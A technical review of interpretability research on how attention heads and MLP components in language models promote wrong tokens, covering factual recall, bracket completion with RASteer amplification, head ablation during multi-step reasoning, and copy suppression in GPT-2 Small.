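In a one-layer model, the direct path from the current token's embedding to the logits is a good candidate for correcting unwanted combinations such as "keep … in bay". This path can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, so it applies the same correction after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. That is harmless here because "in bay" is rare in any text. The model could also use a separate head for each phrase, but there are far more phrases than heads. Elhage and colleagues think that sharing a head probably helps the model overall, though they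 call the unwanted combinations bugs. They often found such bugs in the weights but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions. They also left open whether larger models have these bugs, partly masked by other effects.

The argument about signs applies to deeper models too. Attention only runs backwards, so the residual stream at "keep" contains nothing about the preposition that comes later, and a head that reads from "keep" still can't fit its output to the preposition. But deeper models have more ways to correct the result. An MLP neuron at the preposition can read both the preposition and what the head wrote about "keep", and promote "mind" only when both are present.

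Most heads in these one-layer models are copiers (10 of the 12 in one model, by a summary measure of the OV circuit). When they attend to a token, they raise that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. One likely reason is that a head with an internal width of 64 can only combine 64 patterns of logit changes over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it can't adjust each token's logit separately.

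### Partial evidence that adds up

Even when a head's output suits the token it attends to, that token may not determine the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* examines this in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts cover ten relations, including a person's sport and a country's capital. The paper uses only prompts for which the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest.

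They split each head's contribution to the right answer by the token it came from. They called a head a subject head if its average contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") was more than ten times that from the relation ("is in the country of"), a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They also measured what the MLP layers write at the final position.

| Component | What it raises | Share of the right answer's logit | Rise in loss without its direct path to the logits |
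|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them | 18% | 17–250% |
| Relation heads | many answers of the kind the prompt asks for | 24% | 11–710% |
| Mixed heads | both of these, often with the right answer near the top | 27% | 69–375% |
| MLP layers | many answers of the kind the prompt asks for | 30% | 105–714% |

The last column gives the range over eight relations. The researchers' conclusion that losing any of the four does significant harm is too strong for some relations. Removing relation heads raises the loss on questions about a food's main nutrient by only 11%, and removing subject heads raises the loss on questions about sports by 17%. The shares in the third column leave out components that lower the right answer's logit, so they show how the promotion divides among the four mechanisms but not how much of it other components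 cancel.

Attention heads and MLP layers also promote wrong tokens. A subject head raises "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head raises "games" most, and raises "soccer", "tennis", "cricket" and "violin" more than "basketball". For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the MLP layers together raise "Niger" most, followed by the first token of "Burkina Faso". "France" is not among the 50 tokens they raise most.

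The researchers also swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different people's sports. Performance did not fall on average, so these heads apparently promote much the same sports whoever the prompt is about.

Together, these contributions produce a good answer because they overlap on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". With only these three tokens, either group alone gives Italy 49%, tied with one wrong answer. The sum is 6 for Italy and 3 for each of the others, which gives Italy 91% without any head lowering the logits of Rome or Spain.

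Outweighing gets harder as the promotions get broader. If $n$ wrong tokens each trail the right one by $g$ logits, the right token's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}$$

With a logit gap of 3 between the right token and each wrong one, the right token's probability is 91% if there are two wrong tokens, but only 29% if there are 50. Doubling every contribution doubles the gap to 6, which raises the probability with 50 wrong tokens to 89%. This fits the researchers' suggestion that small promotions of wrong answers do little harm as long as the combined lead of the right answer is large.

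Real measurements of a single mixed head can show the same overlap. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 22.15 adds 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject tokens and 1.03 from the relation tokens, for a total of 1.43. It adds slightly more to "games" from the relation tokens (1.08) but less from the subject tokens, for a total of 1.35.

Wrongly promoted tokens often still rank high in the model's final output. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. For the Colosseum, the order is Italy, Albania, Rome. Belgium and Albania are countries, but the wrong ones. Paris and Rome are the cities where the landmarks stand, which the prompts didn't ask for.

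The researchers speculate that models add up broad guesses, rather than look up one precise fact, because several simple mechanisms are easier to learn than one that needs more steps in sequence. They illustrate this with a classifier for multiples of 6 in which no part tests for 6 directly. One part adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The first part wrongly promotes 4, but the total for 4 is −0.5, while the total for 12 is +0.5.

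A model could also prevent the wrong promotions by attending to the subject only when the relation requires it. Head 17.2 in Pythia-2.8b partly does this. It extracts facts about countries and attends to the subject more when the prompt asks for a country or city. But the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries.

Larger models may be more selective. In Pythia-6.9b, head 26.6 attends only to the relation, yet raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Blocking attention from the relation tokens to the subject made the head raise the same list of sports for everyone. An earlier head had evidently copied facts about the person into the relation tokens. So relation heads in other transformers need not be as broad as those in the smaller model.

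### Heads with several jobs

The categories of tokens that heads raise don't always match the question. *Summing Up the Facts* ran Pythia-2.8b on 10,000 prompts from a public collection of facts and listed the tokens that important heads raised most. The paper interprets head 22.15 as dealing with both sports and communication, and the head's list includes "television", "radio" and "payment". Head 21.9 raises the name of an athlete's sport, but also words for drinks, guns and stocks. Applying head 21.9's OV circuit to the Colosseum raised "fight".

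Head 18.25 shows how this leads a head to promote wrong tokens. It seems to specialise in transport and things people consume, yet it is the eighth most important mixed head on the prompts about sports and countries. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it adds more to "skating" (0.41) than to the correct answer, "basketball" (0.26). The researchers think it contributes on these prompts because some words belong to more than one category. For example, golf is a sport and a model of car, and a track can be for running or for trains.

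However, a head can write in many directions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a head with several unrelated jobs can therefore keep them separate in its output, and that later components can distinguish them without help from another head. An MLP neuron writes in one fixed direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, it raises the same tokens for both. A head promotes the wrong tokens if its jobs share output directions, or if the conditions for one job are met during another.

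Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for viewing what an attention head does across ordinary text, on Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. One early-layer head was already known to help compute the length of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two parts that a year is split into ("1" and "776" for 1776) and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability".

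To see whether these three patterns are also distinct inside the head, the researchers collected its queries, keys and outputs on the token pairs where it was most active, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. In all three plots, the activations fell into separate clusters for years, words and newlines. Most of the text examples they looked at fitted one of the three patterns. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. Nobody has yet done a stricter test, which would split the head into three that together reproduce its output.

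Recognising what a head does is easier than describing it exactly. The head attends strongly between the parts of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, and neither the examples nor the researchers' analysis of the head's inputs had indicated that limit.

The study's answer-selection head may have only one job, although it looked like another head with several. Earlier work had found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but the ordinary text that activates it most contains no such questions. The head is also active on dialogue between two speakers, for example, and on prompts that ask for the sentiment of a text. In each case, its OV circuit copies content from the attended token. Its QK circuit matches content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to repeat it.

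The plots that separated the line-width head's jobs show one continuous cloud for this head. Features are directions in the model's activity that each stand for a recognisable concept. The features for different kinds of "relevant content" have nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, general job, but they are unsure because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

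A third head, from a middle layer, is only partly explained. It attends from a place to something that does not belong with it. It was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because the head's query and key weights reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their vectors in the residual stream are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The weights turn this into −0.47, while the similarity for cities in other countries stays near zero.

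On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The researchers traced this to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. Other examples of the head's activity had nothing to do with places.

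The researchers call this behaviour same-set suppression, but the name refers to attention. They don't report measuring which tokens' logits the head raises or lowers, so there is no reason yet to count it as a filter. They also didn't measure the promotion of wrong tokens in any of their case studies. They do show that a name taken from one task can badly misdescribe a head, by leaving out its other jobs or by making a general job look specialised.

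In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions within head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, one of the name movers. They used singular value decomposition to split the weights of every head and MLP layer into single-direction terms, as Merullo and colleagues had done for attention heads. They then trained a mask to keep as few terms as possible while preserving the model's predictions on the name-completion task. With about 9% of the terms, accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

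Three of the terms in head 9.6 had recognisable patterns:

- Term 7 separates names from actions. Its activation averages +3.5 on names and −4.4 on words such as "went" and "gave".
- Term 28 is strongest on names, often more so at the first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.
- Term 1 responds to the first token of the text, 20 to 25 times more strongly than to later ones.

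Ahmad and colleagues describe these as independent computations within one head. The evidence for that is thin, and much weaker than the evidence from the clusters in the line-width head. The first two could easily be parts of a single job, since a head that copies names has to find them first. The third has no obvious connection with names, but the researchers found similar terms in other heads, so many heads may share it. They also acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

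### Behaviours that several heads share

Heads that each have several jobs can also share a job, and their combined output may then be right even when each head's output looks wrong. *Summing Up the Facts* gives a theoretical example in which two heads, X and Y, handle three contexts, A, B and C, each named after its right answer. Head X is active in contexts A and B, and head Y is active in contexts A and C.

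| Context | X writes | Y writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A +1, B +2, C −2 | A +1, B −2, C +2 | A +2 |
| B | A +1, B +2, C −2 | nothing | A +1, B +2, C −2 |
| C | nothing | A +1, B −2, C +2 | A +1, B −2, C +2 |

The right answer has the highest total in each context. But in context A, direct logit attribution on X alone would show it promoting B over A, and the same analysis of Y would show it promoting C. Each looks mistaken on its own, but their errors cancel in the total. The researchers first turned to factual recall hoping to find real pairs like this, but concluded that the model did not work this way.

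Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for shared behaviours more broadly, in an 18-layer model. They trained 100,000 features to stand in for an attention layer. Each feature detects something at one token, moves it to other tokens using its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns, and writes in one direction at those tokens. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head's pattern, usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Its features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

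Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and take them as moderate evidence that behaviours are spread over several heads, but redundancy might explain some of the effect. If several heads do nearly the same thing, as induction heads do, a feature limited to one of them will fit less well, even if each head makes sense by itself. The same doubt applies to their evidence that behaviours extend across layers. A dictionary of features trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, but the researchers chose those layers because they contained the clearest induction heads.

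Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a smaller model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which can span all the heads in a layer. They trained the pieces to reproduce the model's output with only a few active on any input, even when an adversary chose which of the unneeded pieces to remove.

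In layer 1 of this model, head 1.1 looks like a standard previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and in most of them one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together drive this attention. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on it.

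The heads do not seem to be copies of each other, because their OV circuits read from largely different parts of the residual stream. Each head probably carries forward different information about the previous token. If so, someone who read only head 1.1's output would miss much of what the layer passes on. The researchers call this evidence weak because the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

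Head 1.1 also does more than attend to the previous token, which gets only about 60% of its attention. The same query piece combines with another key piece to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, again in several heads at once. So behaviours in this layer don't correspond one-to-one with heads.

This still falls short of the pair in the table. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. The previous-token heads don't qualify, because each visibly attends to recent tokens.

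### Telling real wrong promotions from apparent ones

Some promotions count as wrong only because of how the analyst set up the task. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", both "Paris" and "France" are good continuations. If the analyst counts only "Paris" as correct, every head that raises "France" seems to make a mistake. *Summing Up the Facts* mostly avoided prompts like this. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" is not a good continuation, so a head that raises it is promoting a wrong answer.

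A head's label can mislead in the same way. If a researcher knows the answer-selection head only from multiple-choice questions, its activity in a dialogue looks spurious. Luger and colleagues' wider view suggests that the head is performing its usual function. A researcher therefore has to check a promoted token against the text itself, rather than a list of expected answers or the head's supposed purpose, before calling the promotion spurious.

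A head's usual behavior can promote a wrong token. The subject head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan is useful in much of the text that mentions him. But when the next token should be his country, "basketball" is wrong, and the relation heads have to outweigh it. Another example is the promotion of "bay" after "keep … in".

Shared behaviours are harder to classify. In context A, head X's +2 for B is part of the sum, and the model would answer B without Y. By that standard, X really does promote B and Y filters it. But if X and Y always act together in that context, it's just as accurate to say that the pair makes no mistake. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that name movers and negative name movers might form such a unit but doesn't test this. Researchers should at least add up the outputs of heads that act together before treating one of them as a source of errors.

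A mistake in attention doesn't show that a head promotes a wrong token either. In the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that some heads attend from verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to the word "it", apparently to detect phrases like "it is". The heads often do this even when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence. This mistake occurs in ordinary text, not just in a narrow task, but the researchers did not trace its effect on the logits, so it is unclear whether it makes any wrong word more likely. Counting how often a component promotes the wrong token requires a task where a program can check every answer, such as closing brackets in code.

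## When wrong promotions win: closing brackets and multi-step reasoning

A line of Python that begins `print(str(str(454` needs three closing brackets. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Failure by Interference* to study why language models make simple mistakes. They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt has a comment, such as "#print the string 454", followed by an unfinished line with one to four open brackets. The right answer is always a single token, either ")", "))", ")))" or "))))".

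All seven models get at least 99% of the prompts right when one or two brackets are missing. Their accuracy on the harder prompts varies widely:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |

Model size doesn't explain this pattern. GPT-2 XL has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, but it gets every three-bracket prompt wrong. Random guessing among the four tokens would be right a quarter of the time, so something must push GPT-2 XL towards a wrong answer on every prompt.

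### Scoring each component on its own

Rai and colleagues treated each attention head and MLP neuron as if it made its own prediction, and scored its direct logit attribution with two algorithms. The first checks whether the component gives the correct token a higher logit than the other three bracket tokens. A component generalises to a sub-task (a given number of missing brackets) if it passes this check on most of that sub-task's prompts.

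Few heads generalise to even one sub-task, and very few to more than one:

| Model | Heads that generalise to at least one sub-task | To more than one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 of 144 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12 of 384 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 22 of 720 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | about 40 of 1,200 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 20 of 1,024 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 27 of 1,024 | 4 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 33 of 1,024 | 4 |

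Neurons do worse. The researchers list only 15 neurons across all the models that generalise to two sub-tasks, and none that generalise to three. This is because a neuron writes in one fixed direction, so it ranks the four bracket tokens in one order when its activation is positive and in the reverse order when its activation is negative. A neuron can therefore rank at most two of the four tokens first.

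Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b (L19N11 in the paper) generalises to the one-bracket and four-bracket sub-tasks. Its output vector raises both ")))" and "))))" in a fixed proportion. It can't raise "))))" on a four-bracket prompt without also raising ")))", so another component has to separate the two.

Heads don't have this limit. L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b is the only component in any of the seven models that generalises to all four sub-tasks. On this dataset, it's more accurate on its own than the full model. The model adds the head's output to the outputs of many other components, and on some prompts those raise a wrong token's score enough to outweigh it. The head's test is also easier, since it only has to rank four tokens correctly, while the model's answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary.

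CodeLlama-7b is Llama2-7b with further training on code. In Llama2-7b, head 30.0 generalises only to the two-bracket and three-bracket sub-tasks. The further training may have extended what this head could already do, though it also changed the rest of the model.

A head can track brackets accurately and still promote the wrong token. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), an earlier study of CodeLlama-7b, found heads that precisely track how many brackets the text has already closed. Some of these heads promote the right number of missing brackets and others don't, so they can help or harm the prediction.

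### High recall but low precision

The first algorithm looks only at which token comes first. The second counts a component as promoting a token whenever it raises that token's logit above a threshold, so one component can promote several tokens on the same prompt. For each component and token, this gives two measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{prompts where it promotes the token and the token is right}}{\text{prompts where the token is right}}$$

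$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{prompts where it promotes the token and the token is right}}{\text{prompts where it promotes the token}}$$

A head that promoted all four tokens on every prompt would have perfect recall but would not help the model choose between them. Its precision would be only 25% if the four sub-tasks were equally common.

In all seven models, most components had low recall and low precision. A small group had high recall, but none had high precision. Components that reliably promote the right token also promote it, or its rivals, when they shouldn't. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, and it is the same as the spurious promotion described in earlier sections.

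A component with low precision can still be useful, because the threshold ignores how much the component raises each token. Head 30.0 must also promote wrong tokens often enough to lack high precision, but it nearly always ranks the right token first.

### When an unselective sum is right, and when it isn't

In this example with invented numbers, the right answer is ")))". Components A and B both promote it, but each promotes a wrong token just as strongly.

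| Component | "))" | ")))" | "))))" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| B | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total of A and B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of all three | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A and B together get the right answer because it is the token they both promote, as with subject and relation heads in factual recall. Component C then promotes "))" strongly enough to outweigh ")))", although the signal for ")))" is as strong as before. *Failure by Interference* takes its title from this pattern, in which faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones.

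Whether extra components help depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose that each of $m$ components favours the right token over one rival by $\delta$ on average, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average total lead is $m\delta$, but the errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. The lead relative to the error is

$$\frac{m\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

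which grows as components are added. But if every component also favours the same rival by $b$, the average lead is $m(\delta - b)$. When $b$ is larger than $\delta$, adding components makes the model more reliably wrong. GPT-2 XL's score of 0% looks like this second case, since independent errors would leave some prompts right.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

If the right signal is present but too weak, strengthening it should correct the answer. In the example, multiplying A and B by $\alpha$ gives $4\alpha$ to ")))" and $2\alpha + 3$ to "))", so ")))", the right token, wins once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. This happens even though C hasn't changed and A and B are no more selective.

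RASteer, the method that Rai and colleagues built on this idea, ranks the heads by how reliably they promote the right token, then multiplies the outputs of the top few by a number between 1.1 and 2.0. The ranking uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. RASteer amplifies the same heads at every token position and on every sub-task, so it can be applied without knowing how many brackets are missing. Rai and colleagues choose the multiplier for each model using a separate set of prompts.

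On 150 test prompts per sub-task, amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% to about 100%, both with three missing brackets and with four. Five heads were enough for three brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Amplifying neurons had much less effect, and amplifying 60 of them did not change GPT-2 XL's three-bracket score.

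Ranking heads by recall worked better than ranking them by precision. That makes sense if the model depends on many heads that each promote a broad set of tokens, with those sets overlapping on the right token.

The researchers also used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, to check whether amplifying the top 20 heads damaged the models' other coding abilities. CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87% (one fewer problem solved), Pythia-6.9b's rose from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), and Llama2-7b's rose from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more). Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

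Arithmetic was a harder test. The prompts combined two whole numbers between 0 and 500, and the researchers amplified the 30 heads with the highest recall:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

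Pythia-6.9b gained 20 points on multiplication, but most other gains were small. Amplification can only help if some heads already promote the right answer. GPT-2 XL may have no such heads for addition, whereas on the bracket task it had enough for amplification to raise its accuracy from 0% to about 100%.

RASteer's failure on GPT-2 Small is harder to explain. The model has only one head that generalises to the four-bracket sub-task, but GPT-2 Medium also has only one, and RASteer worked there. The top 60 heads also have similar F1 scores in the two models, so GPT-2 Small's heads don't seem to be noisier. Rai and colleagues conclude that some unexplored factor is responsible.

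They also warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well RASteer works. The training and test prompts come from the same templates, so near-perfect scores may not carry over to brackets in ordinary code. They add that RASteer assumes components simply add up, which may overlook components that actively suppress noise. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report evidence of such opposition in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, finding that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open-source models.

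RASteer's success shows that amplifying the output of the reliable heads can let them outweigh the faulty components. It doesn't show which components caused the mistake, because the method leaves the faulty ones in place.

### Why heads from a circuit were worse targets

Rai and colleagues compared RASteer with a method that ranks heads by circuit analysis. They used activation patching to measure how much each head mattered when the model answered correctly, then amplified the heads that mattered most. This worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, amplifying up to 60 of these heads did not fix the four-bracket sub-task, and performance fell as they amplified more heads.

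The comparison is somewhat unfair to circuit analysis. The patching method needs prompts that the model gets right, and no GPT-2 model got any four-bracket prompt right, so the rankings for those models came only from easier sub-tasks. This can't fully explain the results, though, because the GPT-2 XL ranking used only one- and two-bracket prompts and still worked.

Another experiment on GPT-2 Medium points to a further cause. Amplifying RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy on the four-bracket sub-task. Adding five heads that the circuit analysis had found at earlier token positions to the amplified set reduced accuracy to 4%, and adding ten reduced it to almost zero.

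Heads at earlier positions can't write directly to the final logits, so they affect the answer through later heads and MLP layers, which respond nonlinearly. If a head's output helps determine where a later head attends, doubling that output can shift the attention to a different token instead of doubling a useful contribution. Amplifying a component can therefore be harmful even if the component is necessary at its normal strength.

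In CodeLlama-7b, three of RASteer's top five heads were also among the circuit's top five, and amplifying only those three gave about 100% accuracy. In Pythia-6.9b, the two methods shared only one top-five head, and amplifying it alone did nothing. Amplifying the other four heads from either method gave about 100%, so two separate sets of heads could correct the same mistake.

### Wrong and right answers side by side in multi-step reasoning

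Models that reason in writing also fail at tasks they can otherwise do when those tasks require enough steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for the heads responsible. Their seven tasks include multiplying long numbers, counting objects and tracking a coin that up to 50 people in turn either flip or leave alone.

A written solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so the researchers first had to find where it goes wrong. They sorted the first error in each solution by type and found that one or two types usually dominated. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tracked a coin through 50 steps, 78.6% of its errors were writing the wrong person's name. Identifying the common error types let the researchers study a single next-token prediction, as in the bracket task.

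The researchers compared ten correct and ten wrong predictions at such positions. To find the heads that write the answer, they subtracted each head's output from the residual stream just after its layer and measured the relative fall in the predicted token's probability. Six of the ten most important heads were the same for correct and wrong predictions. In the wrong cases, the wrong name ranked between second and third on average in the outputs of heads 22.1 and 23.11, and the right name ranked between fourth and fifth. These heads promote both names, much as the components in the bracket task promote several bracket tokens.

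To find the heads that determine which name the model predicts, Li and colleagues zero-ablated each head at every token position and measured how much the probability of the model's original prediction fell. Removing any one of ten "basic" heads reduced this probability almost to zero, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The other important heads formed two groups with almost no overlap. Li and colleagues call those that support correct predictions "correct processing heads" and those that support wrong predictions "erroneous processing heads".

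In the cases where the model had been wrong, switching off any one of heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 13.14 raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. Some increase is expected, because probabilities sum to one and the researchers had looked for heads whose removal makes the wrong name less likely. But the lost probability could have gone to any token, and removing a basic head also made the wrong name less likely without making the right one more likely.

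The researchers then tested the effect of switching off single erroneous processing heads on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions for each of two tasks, coin tracking and multiplication. This corrected many of the errors and left the correct predictions largely intact. In the coin task, 14 of the 15 heads that mattered most for the corrected predictions also mattered most for predictions that were correct from the start. This supports the claim that the model already had a working mechanism for reaching the right answer.

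The label "erroneous" is more doubtful. Three of the four heads above are in the first layer, where a head can read only token embeddings, so they can't be following a wrong line of reasoning. They more likely contribute something that later components misuse in these contexts. Heads 0.3 and 3.11 are among the basic heads in the coin task, but the researchers also list both as erroneous heads to switch off in other cases, so whether a head is harmful depends on the task. Zero ablation also adds uncertainty because removing a first-layer head's usual output changes the input to every later layer.

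Such repairs call for caution because an intervention can restore an answer without reversing whatever caused the error. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines skills that interfere with each other. Transplanting a working internal state restored the missing behaviour in 19 of 30 tests on the smaller model, but none of the tested interventions revealed a local mechanism sufficient to explain the failure.

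### Switching heads off during generation

Li and colleagues used their finding to build a method called test-time correction of reasoning, or TCR. It uses a list of eight to ten heads per model and monitors the entropy of each next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is. When the entropy exceeds 0.3, a small trained model selects three heads from the list. TCR switches off each one separately and takes a majority vote on the next token. In a second version, TCR-gold, an oracle provides the exact locations of the errors but not the correct tokens.

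Average accuracy over the seven tasks was:

| Model | Original | TCR | TCR-gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The gap between the last two columns is the performance lost by missing errors or intervening in the wrong places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average entropy of wrong predictions was below 0.3 on all seven tasks, so TCR probably misses many errors because the model is too confident in them. Choosing the right head also matters, since selecting heads from the list at random gave worse results on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

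Even perfect error detection (TCR-gold) didn't always help. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct stayed at 0% on multiplication. Perhaps the model can't compute the right answer at some step, or perhaps it can, but no single head on the list is suppressing that answer.

The same approach raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from 60.1% to 64.5%. The researchers also tried a simpler version, with one chosen head per task, on DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to check and revise its own reasoning. That model's average accuracy on three tasks rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its responses became about 14% shorter.

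## Heads that lower a token already predicted

Two heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. This hurts performance on the task, and the task alone doesn't show why they do it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper) on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit, and that this rule describes most of what the head does. They call this behavior copy suppression, and use the broader term negative heads for any heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens.

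### From a prediction to its suppression

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Copy suppression helps in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers copy "love" from the text, so the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next token.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends there.
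3. The head's OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into an output that lowers the logit of "love".

Because only relative logits matter, lowering "love" makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues give these examples from web text:

| Text so far | Wrong completion that the head lowers | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | Adobe | passwords |
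| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | Beijing | Northeastern |
| "successfully stopped cocaine and" | cocaine | alcohol |

To see how typical such cases are, they looked at the 5% of predictions where the head reduces the loss most, which account for half of its total benefit. (Loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the actual next token.) In 80% of a sample of these predictions, some token already in the text was among the ten the model favoured most just before the head, among the two the head attended to most, and among the ten the head lowered most.

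The head also lowers tokens closely related to the one it attends to. After "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", it attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping", which helps because the next word is "sealing". In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most lowered but not the most lowered. In these cases, the most lowered token was usually a variant of the attended one, such as a plural or a capitalised form.

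### Evidence from the weights

If head 10.7 follows this rule, its weights should make it attend to a token when that token is predicted, and lower the token's logit when it does. McDougall and colleagues tested both effects for every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, without running the model on any text.

They represented a predicted token $t$ by its unembedding vector $u_t$, because writing in that direction raises the token's logit. They represented a token $s$ in the text by $e_s$, the output of the first MLP layer when it sees only that token. Ignoring normalisation, and with $e_s$ as a row and $u_t$ as a column, the two links are

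$$\text{OV}(s,t) = e_s W_{OV}\, u_t, \qquad \text{QK}(t,s) = u_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_s^{\top}$$

The first is the change in $t$'s logit if the head puts all its attention on $s$. The second measures how strongly a prediction of $t$ draws the head's attention to $s$.

For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "that". On real text, when the head gave a token at least a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most lowered in 78% of cases. In the head's QK circuit, a prediction of a token matches that same token better than any other for 95.7% of tokens.

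GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token might also produce that match. To check this, the researchers replaced $u_t$ with $e_t$ on the query side, and the match became much weaker. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which does look for copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern.

These idealised vectors do not fully explain the head's attention on real text. When the researchers reduced the head's actual queries to the direction of the predicted token, attention to that token often fell considerably. The head also relies on other information in the query, which the researchers could not identify.

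### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect on web text comes from copy suppression. They designed an ablation that removes everything else from the head's output.

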